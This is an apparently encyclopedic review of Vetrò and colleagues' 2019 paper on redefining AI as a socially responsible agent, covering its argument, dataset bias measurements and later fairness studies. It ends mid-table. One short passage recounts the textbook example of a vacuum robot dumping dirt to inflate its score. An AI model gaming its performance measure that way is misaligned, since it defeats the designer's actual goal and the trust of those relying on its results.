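# "AI: From Rational Agents to Socially Responsible Agents" (Vetrò, Santangelo, Beretta and De Martin, 2019)

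## The paper, its origins and its argument

"AI: From Rational Agents to Socially Responsible Agents" is a conceptual paper about the standard definition of artificial intelligence (AI) and its consequences for people whom software helps to judge, such as loan applicants, job seekers and prisoners hoping for probation. Its four authors, Vetrò and colleagues (2019), worked at the Politecnico di Torino, a technical university in northern Italy. They start from a well-known textbook's definition of an AI system as a *rational agent*, which chooses the action expected to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and the knowledge built into it. The performance measure is the standard the designer sets for scoring the agent's success. Vetrò and colleagues argue that such agents repeat the injustices present in their data. They propose a second definition alongside the first,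 AI as a *socially responsible agent*, meaning a system designed to increase social fairness as well as perform its task. They also measure bias in three public datasets to illustrate the danger.

### Publication and authors

The paper appears on pages 291 to 304 of volume 21, issue 3 of the journal *Digital Policy, Regulation and Governance*. The British Library catalogue has two records of it, dated 20 February and 13 May 2019. The special issue, "Artificial Intelligence: beyond the hype", is dated 17 July 2019 on the page of its opening editorial. In *Guest editorial*, Simon (2019) wrote that the issue aimed to look for possible answers to what AI is and to describe its applications and problems. He grouped the paper with two others on societal issues, one on how earlier waves of computing affected workers and one on HAL, the computer in the film *2001*. The University of Turin's repository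 lists 31 Scopus citations for the paper.

The authors call this a "conceptual paper" and describe their method as reasoning by argument from experience, with "a small proof of concept" on real data, so it contains no experiment in which an AI system makes decisions. The accepted manuscript, which is free to read in the Politecnico's repository, differs a little in wording from the published version. The phrase "a novel perspective" on the ethics of AI in the manuscript's abstract is "a critical analysis" in the published one.

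All four authors belonged to the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at the Politecnico. According to a table at the end of the manuscript, Antonio Vetrò and Antonio Santangelo conceived the paper and wrote the draft, and Vetrò also devised the methodology. Elena Beretta analysed the data and drew the figures. Juan Carlos De Martin reviewed and edited the paper with the other three.

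Vetrò is a software engineer. In his doctoral thesis, listed on his Politecnico di Torino profile, he tested whether automatic analysis of source code improves the code's quality, and he sits on an international committee for software quality standards. According to his Nexa Center profile, Santangelo is a semiotician, someone who studies how people draw meaning from signs and texts. Their different backgrounds may explain why the paper includes both numerical thresholds for its datasets and discussion of an agent's "vision of the world".

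### The link to the White Paper

The paper takes its ethical principles from a government White Paper that two of its authors helped to write. The Agency for Digital Italy (AGID) is the public body that oversees information technology in the Italian state. According to the Nexa Center, AGID asked De Martin to join a task force of experts on AI in the public sector, and commissioned the Center to turn the task force's work into the White Paper. The Center received 34,400 euros for the project, which ran from October 2017 to June 2018. The Center lists De Martin as coordinator, Santangelo as author and Eleonora Bassi as an adviser. Vetrò and colleagues thank Bassi for legal advice.

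The Agency for Digital Italy's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence at the service of citizens* appeared in March 2018. Its credited author is the task force. De Martin is listed as one of thirty people on the task force's coordination board, and Santangelo and the Center are thanked "for their collaboration in drafting". Either man may therefore have contributed little to some of the text.

Vetrò and colleagues cite the White Paper under AGID's name and do not mention their connection with it. When they recommend its principles to designers of AI, they are partly citing themselves. The principles may be good, but their presence in the White Paper is not an independent endorsement.

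### What a rational agent is

The definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, begins with the agent itself, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A robot has cameras and motors; a program has incoming files and outgoing messages. What it is rational for an agent to do then depends on four things:

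- **Percepts.** A percept is what the agent takes in at a given instant, and the percept sequence is everything it has taken in so far. For software that decides on loans, the percepts include the details on an application form.
- **Actions.** These are the options open to the agent. The loan software can lend or refuse.
- **Built-in knowledge.** This is what the agent has from its designer before it perceives anything. A statistical model that the lender fitted to past loans belongs here.
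- **Performance measure.** This scores the sequence of states that the environment goes through as a result of the agent's actions. For a lender it might be profit.

Russell and Norvig warn that the performance measure is hard to get right. If a designer scores a robot vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it collects in a shift, a rational robot can raise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again. In their words, "what you ask for is what you get", and they advise scoring the clean floor instead. A performance measure can also include several goals. Theirs for an automated taxi covers safety, legality and comfort as well as profit, and they note that some of these goals conflict.

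The definition also fits into a formula. Let *a* stand for an available action, *s* for a possible outcome, *e* for the percept sequence, *k* for the built-in knowledge and *U* for the score that the performance measure gives an outcome. The rational action *a\** is then

*a\** = argmaxₐ Σₛ P(*s* | *a*, *e*, *k*) × *U*(*s*)

An action's expected utility is the sum of the scores of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a broader version, in which the designer picks the best complete rule of behaviour for a whole class of environments. According to the same entry, building a perfectly rational agent is usually impossible, since even flawless chess would take too much computation, so programmers settle for approximations.

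To illustrate the rule, suppose a lender cares only about the average payout. The lender gains 100 when a borrower repays, loses 500 when the borrower defaults, and neither gains nor loses by refusing the loan. If the probability of repayment is *p*, the expected value of the loan is 100*p* − 500(1 − *p*). Russell and Song give this form for any gamble with two monetary outcomes in *Rational Decisions*, a set of lecture slides from the University of California, Berkeley. They add that most people dislike risk and value such a gamble at less than its average payout.

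The agent lends at *p* = 0.9, where the loan is worth 90 − 50 = +40, and refuses at *p* = 0.8, where it is worth 80 − 100 = −20. The loan breaks even at *p* = 5/6, or about 0.83.

Now suppose that 900 of every 1,000 past borrowers from one neighbourhood repaid, but a clerk wrongly recorded 100 of them as defaulters. The agent learns a repayment rate of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Under the same rule, with the same gain of 100 and loss of 500, it therefore turns away applicants from that neighbourhood. The error denies them loans and loses the lender an average gain of 40 per loan.

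The record might instead be correct. Perhaps only 800 in 1,000 repaid, because employers had long discriminated against people from that neighbourhood and their incomes were unsteady. The agent refuses again, and this time refusing is more profitable. Since the data has no error to correct, a different outcome would require changing what the agent maximises, putting a limit on it, or doing something about the incomes.

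### The argument in steps

Vetrò and colleagues do not number their premises, but their reasoning has this shape:

1. Engineers build mainstream AI systems to maximise a performance measure.
2. Which action maximises that measure depends on the knowledge the agent contains.
3. That knowledge comes from data that record unjust social patterns.
4. An agent that only maximises will therefore continue those patterns or make them worse.
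5. AI therefore needs a second definition beside the first.

Vetrò and colleagues state premise 1 strongly, writing that the textbook definition "currently drives the development of most AI systems". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the idea that the definition is influential, calling Russell and Norvig "remarkably successful evangelists" for it, but Simon wrote in the same special issue as their paper that there is no real consensus on any definition of AI. Neither remark settles whether a bank's programmers build a credit model in a particular way because of a textbook, and Vetrò and colleagues offer no evidence on that. Their argument requires only that the systems in question optimise some target, and a model fitted to predict default does so whether or not its makers have read Russell and Norvig.

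Premise 2 follows directly from the formula, since the probabilities depend on *k*. But Vetrò and colleagues use "forms of knowledge" too broadly. They write that an agent's action follows from a certain vision of the world and also from a conviction about "what the world should become". Russell and Norvig distinguish the two. In the loan example, the repayment rate is a belief about the world, while the 100 and the 500 represent what the lender wants. Better records can correct the lender's belief about the repayment rate but have no bearing on what the lender wants.

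Premise 3 covers both the wrong and the correct versions of the neighbourhood's repayment record, since Vetrò and colleagues say that databases, "even if accurate", represent certain distortions of society. They illustrate the premise with a thought experiment from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). If American universities had trained their admission models on data from the 1960s, the models would have learned to recognise successful white men, and few women would now be enrolled. This could happen even if all the data were accurate. Vetrò and colleagues also support the premise with their own measurements on the three datasets and with published cases of harm in criminal justice, advertising and lending.

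The paper states premise 4 in a stronger and a weaker form. It first says that when the world's biases enter agents that only maximise, "certain injustices can only be perpetuated and exacerbated". About a page later, it says only that such a design "does not avoid the risk" of discriminatory decisions. The weaker claim is easier to defend. Russell and Norvig's rational agent has to learn from what it perceives and make up for faulty built-in knowledge, so in principle it could discover the clerk's mistake. But an applicant whom the lender refuses never gets the chance to repay, so the error can remain indefinitely. An agent could avoid this by making some loans in order to learn from them. Russell and Norvig count such information gathering as part of rationality, but a system that only applies a model to each new application does not do it.

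Vetrò and colleagues conclude that the second definition should be used "in parallel" with the first, which they credit with supplying the same few building blocks for anything from a simple voice translator to a self-driving car. A reader could accept the first four steps of the argument and still dispute this fifth one, because step 4 concerns agents that *only* maximise some narrow score, and the textbook lets a designer write a broader one. If a taxi's performance measure can include obeying the law, a lender's could presumably include treating applicants fairly, and the original definition would cover it.

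Vetrò and colleagues twice misleadingly call the mainstream approach "deterministic", first when they introduce the harms and again just before they propose the new definition. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig call an environment deterministic when the present state and the agent's action completely fix what happens next, and stochastic otherwise. They treat most real situations as stochastic, and they define rationality in terms of *expected* performance because the agent cannot know how things will turn out, just as the lender in the example never knows whether a given borrower will repay.

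The authors may have meant something looser, such as a mechanical procedure that looks objective because a computer carries it out. Their second use of the word fits that reading, where they say a deterministic approach can give the impression of a "scientific and objective" basis for decisions. Simon repeats that sentence almost word for word in his editorial, without comment. None of the five steps in the paper's argument depends on the word.

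## How the paper measures bias in three datasets

Vetrò and colleagues measured disproportion and collinearity, two properties of a dataset that they think can lead to discriminatory decisions, to support premise 3, that AI systems learn from data that record unjust social patterns. They looked for disproportion in data on Taiwanese credit card holders and on criminal defendants in Florida, and for collinearity in the credit card data and a survey of Portuguese school students.

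The credit card analysis also appears, in largely the same words, in *Ethical and Socially-Aware Data Labels* (Beretta, Vetrò and colleagues, 2019), a conference paper that three of the four authors wrote with Bruno Lepri. That paper proposed a warning label for datasets, so that software engineers would know about the risks before using the data.

### Disproportion

Disproportion is an unequal number of records for the different groups in a dataset. Vetrò and colleagues use sampling to explain why this is a danger. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. In simple random sampling, the most common kind, every possible set of people of a given size is equally likely to be chosen, so the groups' shares in the sample tend to match their shares in the population.

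Companies buy much of the data they use for automated decisions or collect it as a by-product of their business, so some people are more likely to appear in it than others. If poorer people are less likely to appear, for example, the average income calculated from the data will be too high. An analyst who deliberately studies only high earners does not have this problem, because they make no claim about anyone else. Vetrò and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Lum and Isaac of software that predicts drug crime. The software's police data under-represented white drug users, and the software kept directing patrols to areas where non-white people lived.

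But the paper tends to conflate unequal numbers with misrepresentation, which is a different fault. Suppose that a tenth of a town's adults are over 70. A random sample of 1,000 adults will include about 100 of them, so it will be representative even though the age groups are unequal in size. A sample with 500 people over 70 and 500 under would be balanced but would misrepresent the town. The counts alone don't show whether a dataset is representative.

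### Collinearity

Collinearity is a strong linear relation among the variables used to make a prediction. In the extreme case, a dataset gives each person's height in both inches and centimetres, and a regression cannot separate their effects. When the relation is close but not perfect, small changes in the data can cause large changes in the estimates. Vetrò and colleagues advise avoiding correlations above 0.9.

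Checking the variables in pairs is not enough. If a lender records income, spending and saving, no two of them need be highly correlated, yet any one follows exactly from the other two. Vetrò and colleagues therefore also use the variance inflation factor (VIF):

VIFᵢ = 1 / (1 − Rᵢ²)

Here Rᵢ² is the share of the variation in variable *i* that a linear regression on the other variables explains. A variable with no linear relation to the others has a VIF of 1. Vetrò and colleagues treat collinearity as strong when the VIF exceeds 10, which means an R² above 0.9. The two thresholds are not equivalent, since a correlation of 0.9 between two variables gives an R² of 0.81 and a VIF of only about 5.3.

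Collinearity can lead to discrimination through proxies, which are variables that reveal a protected attribute. A lender can delete race from its records and still have postcodes that reveal it. But the thresholds of 0.9 and 10 are meant to keep regression estimates precise, and a proxy can do harm well below them. If postcode and the other variables accounted for half of the variation in race, the VIF for race would be 2, well under the limit of 10, yet a model could still recover much of the deleted information.

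Correlations and VIFs suit numerical variables. For categories such as sex or marital status, Vetrò and colleagues use the Pearson residual:

residual = (*O* − *E*) / √*E*

*O* is the observed number of people in one cell of a table, such as men who defaulted, and *E* is the number expected if the two variables were unrelated. A positive residual means the cell has more people than expected.

### Who is in the credit card data

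The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) contains 23 variables on 30,000 clients, covering April to September 2005. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the clients were customers of an important Taiwanese bank, and researchers assembled the data after a wave of defaults connected with the over-issuing and overuse of credit cards.

Vetrò and colleagues report that 60% of the clients are women, that 46.7% "have attended university", and that married and single people are equally common. The last two statements need correcting. The UCI Machine Learning Repository codes graduate school separately, so the 46.7% leaves out clients with postgraduate education, who presumably attended university too. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, counted 13,659 married people (45.5%) and 15,964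 single people (53.2%) among the same clients.

Vetrò and colleagues call age the most disproportionate of the four protected attributes, with the largest group between 25 and 40, and advise caution in using it to predict whether someone will repay. Beretta and colleagues print the evidence, a skewed histogram. Neither paper uses a common scale to compare age with sex or education. A histogram with many age bands will easily look more uneven than a two-bar chart of sex, but splitting the ages at the median would give two equal groups.

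Vetrò and colleagues admit that they know neither the groups' real shares in the source population nor the sampling method, if there was one. This gap is serious because, without population figures, there is no way to tell whether 60% is too many women, too few or the right number. It is also unclear whether the data should represent the bank's own customers, Taiwanese adults in general or future card applicants. The data could represent one of these populations well and another badly.

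### Who defaults

In the collinearity test on these data, Vetrò and colleagues compared each protected attribute with default. They found that default was associated with education (*p* below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), gender (*p* = 4.5 × 10⁻¹²) and marital status (*p* = 7.8 × 10⁻⁷), and described it as "highly correlated" with education. A *p*-value is the probability of an association at least as strong as the one observed if the variables were unrelated. These values make chance a very poor explanation, but they do not measure how strong the associations are.

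Le Quy and colleagues found that 24.2% of the 11,888 men defaulted, compared with 20.8% of the 18,112 women. If default were unrelated to gender, about 2,630 men would have defaulted at the overall rate, but about 2,875 did. The residual is therefore 245/√2,630, or about 4.8, which agrees within rounding with the 4.7 on Vetrò and colleagues' plot.

A gap of 3.4 percentage points amounts to a correlation of about 0.04, so sex accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in default. The *p*-value is tiny because there are 30,000 clients. The same two default rates in a sample of 1,000 would give a *p*-value of about 0.2, which most researchers would not report as a finding.

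The other two associations are also weak. Cramér's V, which measures association between categories on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.03 for marital status. Vetrò and colleagues do not give enough detail to calculate it exactly for education, but their largest residual is 6.7 in absolute value and the table has ten cells, so V is at most about 0.12.

In their introduction, Vetrò and colleagues warn of lending software that favours men. In these data, however, men default more often, so a model that used sex to predict default would, other things being equal, slightly favour women. That may still be unfair, but it is the opposite of the bias the paper warns about.

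The paper defines collinearity as a relation among the variables used to make the prediction, so a relation between a protected attribute and default, which is the outcome, is not collinearity. Le Quy and colleagues come closer to testing for it, because they looked for links among all the variables and found that sex, education and marital status depend on one another. A relation between a protected attribute and the outcome is still worth knowing about, since a model that predicts default accurately will tend to reproduce it. But it needs a different name, and the thresholds for collinearity do not apply to it.

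### The student survey

The student data come from a survey in Portuguese secondary schools, with 395 students of mathematics and 649 of Portuguese language. From its 33 variables, Vetrò and colleagues randomly chose four numerical ones to predict how much alcohol a student drinks on school days. The VIFs were 1.01 for both health and the quality of family relationships, 1.02 for absences and 1.03 for age.

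Collinearity is almost absent, although they conclude that it is "only moderate". A VIF of 1.02 corresponds to an R² of about 0.02, so the other three variables account for about 2% of the variation in a student's absences. Even for age the figure is about 3%, while the paper's threshold is equivalent to 90%. The result also covers only four of the 33 variables, chosen at random. It would make more sense to start with the variables most likely to be proxies for family background.

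Vetrò and colleagues make the better point, in passing, that whether an attribute deserves protection depends on the system's purpose. Personal information that would be improper to use in a loan decision may be essential for finding students who need help with alcohol.

### The COMPAS records

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed with it in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica limited its analysis to the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to their criminal and jail records (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). A score of 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

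Vetrò and colleagues tabulate these risk levels by ethnic group. The totals and percentages here follow from their counts:

| Group | High | Medium | Low | No rating | Total | Share rated high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,400 | 3,010 | 3,369 | 12 | 9,791 | 34.7% |
| Caucasian | 943 | 1,579 | 3,554 | 10 | 6,086 | 15.5% |
| Hispanic | 191 | 315 | 945 | 0 | 1,451 | 13.2% |
| Asian | 9 | 12 | 50 | 0 | 71 | 12.7% |
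| Native American | 15 | 16 | 26 | 0 | 57 | 26.3% |
| Other | 56 | 150 | 653 | 1 | 860 | 6.5% |

Vetrò and colleagues report that 53.45% of the observations refer to Black people and 33.22% to white people. The total is 18,316, far more than the 11,757 defendants ProPublica kept. Baselight's *COMPAS Recidivism Racial Bias*, a copy of a dataset page on the data-sharing site Kaggle, explains the mismatch. It lists a file of raw scores with 28 columns and 60,843 rows, and another, "cox-violent-parsed", with 52 columns and 18,316 rows. Vetrò and colleagues describe a dataset of 28 variables, which fits the raw scores, but the total in their table matches the row count of "cox-violent-parsed".

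The 18,316 rows of that file cover about 11,000 people. ProPublica prepared it for a survival analysis, which measures how long defendants go without reoffending and leaves out time in jail, when they have little opportunity. Each row covers one period outside jail, so a defendant who went to jail and came out again can have several rows. D-Lab's *Bias in the algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of California, Berkeley, uses a related file and drops the repeated identity numbers before counting how many defendants received each score.

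Counting rows gives extra weight to anyone who went to jail repeatedly. In ProPublica's survival analysis of reoffending in general, 5,147 of the 10,314 defendants were Black (49.9%) and 3,569 were white (34.6%). The effect on risk levels is larger, since about 25% of the rows have a high rating, but only about 18% of defendants do after a clean-up that keeps one row per person and removes faulty records. The 34.7% and 15.5% in the table are therefore shares of records, not the chance that COMPAS rated a Black or white defendant high risk.

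Vetrò and colleagues also misread the table. They write that "the highest levels of reoffending are observed in black individuals", but the columns contain COMPAS's predictions. Actual reoffending is in ProPublica's data, defined as a new arrest within two years. By that definition, 1,901 of 3,696 Black defendants (51.4%) and 966 of 2,454 white defendants (39.4%) reoffended. Both rates are somewhat too high because ProPublica made a processing error when it built its two-year files, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows. Black defendants did have the higher recorded rate of these two groups, but the table is not evidence of that. Judging whether the predictions were fair requires comparing them with outcomes. ProPublica did so and found that COMPAS's false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants.

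Vetrò and colleagues call the racial make-up of the dataset "the underlying reason" for ProPublica's findings, but it cannot be, because ProPublica assembled the dataset after COMPAS had produced the scores. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, had already published a study of the tool's accuracy in 2009. Any disproportion that shaped COMPAS would be in the data Northpointe used to build it, which the paper does not examine.

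The idea of a biased sample does not fit these records well either. ProPublica received the scores of everyone assessed in those two years, so no sampling step favoured one group. The paper does not give the county's population for comparison. If Black residents are over-represented relative to that population, the cause lies in who was arrested and booked. That could well be an injustice of the kind premise 3 describes, but showing that would require evidence about policing.

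### A fairness condition under the wrong name

In their discussion of collinearity, Vetrò and colleagues credit Hardt, Price and Srebro with a "condition of non-collinearity". The condition they go on to describe is *equalized odds*, which Hardt and his co-authors defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It concerns a model's predictions and has nothing to do with linear relations among input variables. Let *A* be the protected attribute, *Y* the true outcome and *Ŷ* the prediction, with *A*, *Y* and *Ŷ* each equal to 0 or 1. Equalized odds requires that

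P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the model is equally likely to make a given prediction regardless of group. The mix-up may come from the word "predictor", which means an input variable in regression but the model's output in the definition of equalized odds.

Vetrò and colleagues then give a wrong example of equalized odds, saying that if income is the variable to be predicted, it must be independent of gender. Equalized odds allows the outcome to differ between groups. Suppose that 80 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men would repay a loan, and that a model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. It approves 76 women and 62 men. The model satisfies equalized odds even though both repayment and approval depend on gender.

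Anyone with a dataset can calculate its disproportion and collinearity, but calculating equalized odds requires predictions as well as outcomes. Of the three datasets, only the COMPAS records include a working system's predictions, and Vetrò and colleagues did not compare those predictions with what the defendants went on to do.

### No agent in the test

Vetrò and colleagues also trained no model. To test a rational agent on the credit card data, they would have had to choose a performance measure, such as the lender's profit, fit a model to predict default and see whom the agent refused. Their measurements cannot replace this test. Knowing that most clients are fairly young, for example, does not reveal whether a model would refuse older applicants too often, accept them too readily or judge them as well as it judges everyone else.

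However, the abstract claims only that the measurements are "sufficient to demonstrate potential risks" of discrimination when rational agents use the data. As a warning, this is fair for the credit card data, where default varies with protected attributes and a model could pick up the difference. It also suits the purpose of Beretta and colleagues, whose label would show engineers where to look for such risks.

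But the standard is very easy to meet. The paper sets no threshold for disproportion, and almost any collection of records about real people is uneven in some respect. With 30,000 clients, a correlation of 0.04 is enough to flag a risk. A label that applies to nearly every dataset gives an engineer little help in deciding which ones are dangerous. Later indexes of balance and experiments with trained models try to remedy this weakness. Vetrò and colleagues also write that their measurements "highlight" how agents that only maximise must perpetuate injustice. This claim goes beyond potential risks to the behaviour of agents they never built.

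## Whether imbalanced data causes discriminatory decisions

Vetrò and colleagues rely on published cases of harm as evidence of how AI systems treat people in practice. Their main examples are risk scores for defendants, predictive policing, online advertising and human annotation. They present unbalanced data as an important cause, but the harms arose in different ways, and equal numbers of records for each group would not have prevented most of them.

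### Unequal errors in COMPAS

ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black people and 23% of white people had such a score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black people and 48% of white people had a low score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* shows that the processing error in ProPublica's two-year files raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on these error rates.

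Defenders of COMPAS instead compared what share of the defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of the Black defendants with such a score did, as did 59% of the white defendants, so the score indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explained how both sides could be right. They set out three conditions that a fair score might have to meet:

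- **Calibration within groups.** If a tool gives some people a 60% probability of reoffending, then 60% of them should reoffend, in each group separately.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do reoffend should also have the same average score in each group.

They proved that no score can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates.

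Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups and scores each person's risk of reoffending as either 20% or 60%, and both scores are accurate in each group. It gives the higher score to 500 people in group A and 250 in group B, so 400 people in A and 300 in B reoffend. Of the 600 people in A who do not reoffend, 200 have the higher score, or 33%. In B, 100 of the 700 who do not reoffend have the higher score, or 14%.

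The gap in this example comes from the two groups' different rates of reoffending. Disproportion cannot be the reason, because the groups are the same size. Black defendants had the higher rate in ProPublica's data, but that rate is based on arrests, and police may arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. That would be *label bias*, a systematic error against one group in the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict.

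Imbalance also doesn't easily explain the direction of the harm. The usual worry is that a model trained on too few members of a small group will make more mistakes about them, but Black defendants were the largest group in the COMPAS records. Vetrò and colleagues suggest that this large share may lead to an "over-estimation of the race attribute", but do not explain how. Training a model on 5,000 records of a group instead of 500 makes its estimate of the group's reoffending rate more precise, but there is no reason to expect the estimate to be higher.

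### The feedback loop in predictive policing

Police databases contain only the crimes that police record, and they record more of them where they patrol more. In HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Kristian Lum explained how prediction software can amplify this bias. The loop has four steps:

1. Police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another and record a larger share of its crimes.
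2. Software that learns from these records predicts more crime there.
3. Police send extra patrols to the neighbourhood.
4. The patrols find more crimes, which go into the records for the next prediction.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug crimes a year, and police record 30 in the first and 20 in the second. The software sends an extra patrol to the first, and the patrol finds another 10. The next year's records show 40 crimes in the first and 20 in the second, so the gap has doubled even though the true numbers are still equal.

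Lum and William Isaac tested the idea with drug crime records from Oakland, California, and an algorithm from PredPol, a company that sells prediction software to police. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, the algorithm would have directed police to target Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although public health data suggested that drug use was about equally common in both groups.

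Vetrò and colleagues describe this loop as something police software was already doing, but Lum and Isaac did not use any of PredPol's actual predictions in their Oakland study, as The Markup (2021) points out. PredPol told a reporter that it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. PredPol thus accepts the point about drug records. The study is therefore good evidence that the loop is possible, but it does not document harm to people in Oakland.

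Of the paper's cases, the crime-prediction software comes closest to its concern with unrepresentative data, but the fault is that crimes are recorded unequally. The software predicts crime from recorded crime, so every unrecorded offence is an error in the outcome it learns, which makes this a form of label bias too. Equalising the number of Black and white people in the records would correct it only if the two groups happened to commit equal numbers of crimes.

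### Names and annotators

The advertising case comes from Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of Google AdSense, which places advertisements. Vetrò and colleagues report that a search for a person's name could bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record, depending on the race associated with the name. The name works as a proxy for race. Vetrò and colleagues do not say how the system came to link certain names with arrest, but it could do so regardless of how many people of each race were in its data.

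The paper's last case concerns the people who label images and text used to train AI systems. Their judgements can vary with their gender, ethnicity or social origin. If they tend to read anger into the faces of one group, for instance, having them label more photographs of that group only adds more wrong labels.

### Balance indexes as warnings

In *A data quality approach to the identification of discrimination risk*, Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati (2021) tested whether disproportion, which they call imbalance, could serve as a warning of unfair decisions. They compared four indexes that score a dataset from 0 (everyone in one category) to 1 (equal numbers in every category). They classed scores below 0.33 as imbalanced, scores above 0.67 as balanced and those in between as uncertain.

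In the formulas below, *m* is the number of categories and *f*ᵢ is the share of records in category *i*. The scores use the six race counts from the COMPAS table in the 2019 paper:

| Index | Formula | COMPAS race score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | *m*/(*m* − 1) × (1 − Σ*f*ᵢ²) | 0.71 | Balanced |
| Shannon | −(1/ln *m*) × Σ*f*ᵢ ln *f*ᵢ | 0.61 | Uncertain |
| Simpson | 1/(*m* − 1) × (1/Σ*f*ᵢ² − 1) | 0.29 | Imbalanced |
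| Imbalance ratio | smallest *f*ᵢ / largest *f*ᵢ | 0.006 | Imbalanced |

The same counts can therefore be rated balanced, uncertain or extremely imbalanced, depending on the index. The imbalance ratio is so low because it compares only the smallest group, 57 Native Americans, with the largest, 9,791 African-Americans. For African-Americans and Caucasians alone it would be 0.62. The indexes also don't register which group is larger. If the African-American and Caucasian counts were swapped, all four scores would stay the same, so no one can tell from them which group a system is likely to harm.

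Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati applied the indexes to 30 protected attributes in six datasets, including COMPAS, the Taiwanese credit card data and records of young offenders in Catalonia. The two justice datasets already contained risk scores. For the other four, they trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest.

They measured unfairness by two criteria. *Independence* requires equal acceptance rates in every group. They measured *separation*, also called equalized odds, by the gaps in true positive rates and in false positive rates. For an attribute with more than two groups, they averaged the gaps over all pairs.

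If imbalance signals unfairness, a higher balance score should go with a smaller gap between groups, giving a negative correlation. The imbalance ratio had the strongest negative correlations, at −0.51 for acceptance rates, −0.67 for true positive rates and −0.29 for false positive rates. The Gini index had the weakest, at −0.28, −0.47 and 0.01. Age in the COMPAS data was one of the clear exceptions. It was fairly balanced by most of the indexes, but the gaps between age groups were between 0.21 and 0.28 on all three measures.

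Correlations of this size would be useful in a warning system, but they may partly reflect how the measures work. An attribute with many categories usually has some tiny ones, which push the imbalance ratio towards zero. Error rates in tiny groups also vary widely by chance, which widens the average gap. Eight of the 30 attributes have an imbalance ratio that rounds to zero, and all eight have at least three categories. One is country of origin in the Catalan data, with 35 categories and gaps of more than 0.4.

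Differences in how common an outcome is also complicate comparisons between datasets. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) examined all 553,270,671 possible sets of results for 56 people in two groups. They found that the gap in true positive rates is more sensitive to how common the positive outcome is than the gap in overall accuracy is. Two datasets can therefore have different gaps in true positive rates partly because, say, default is rarer in one than in the other.

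Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati acknowledge that other factors may have affected their results, especially where they did not know which model had produced the scores. They soon ran a more controlled test, reported in *Detecting Discrimination Risk in Automated Decision-Making Systems with Balance Measures* (Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano, 2021). They made 2,500 versions of the credit card data with different mixes of education levels, by removing some clients and generating artificial ones, and fitted a model to each version.

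The correlations weakened to between −0.018 and −0.103, and the imbalance ratio went from the best index to the worst. Mecati and colleagues still concluded that measuring imbalance can identify the risk of unfairness, because all the correlations were negative and all but one were statistically significant. But with 2,500 versions even a very weak relation is significant, as it was with 30,000 credit card clients in the 2019 paper. A correlation of −0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation. Extreme imbalance sometimes coincided with large gaps in true positive rates, of up to 23 percentage points, so imbalance may matter more in rare cases than on average.

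### Changing the data on purpose

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, directly compared three possible causes of discriminatory decisions. They studied eight pairs of a dataset and a protected attribute, using five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. In each pair, one group was historically disadvantaged, such as women or Black defendants.

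They added bias only to the data used to build the models and left the test data alone. Mecati and colleagues, by contrast, drew their test clients from the altered data. Ceccon and colleagues also withheld the protected attribute from the models and repeated each experiment ten times. They changed the data in these ways:

- **Underrepresentation.** They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group.
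- **Label bias.** They changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. This is the clerk's error from the loan example, made on purpose.
- **Proxies.** They removed the variables most closely related to the protected attribute one at a time, to see how much label bias mattered as the proxies became weaker.

Their main measure was the gap between the groups' true positive rates. In the COMPAS data, for example, the favourable outcome is not reoffending, so the true positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the model correctly predicted would not. They measured proxies by how well a second model could work out a person's group from the other variables, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are their average results, using logistic regression for the tables and neural networks for the images:

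| Dataset and attribute | Original gap | Gap with group removed | Gap with all favourable labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
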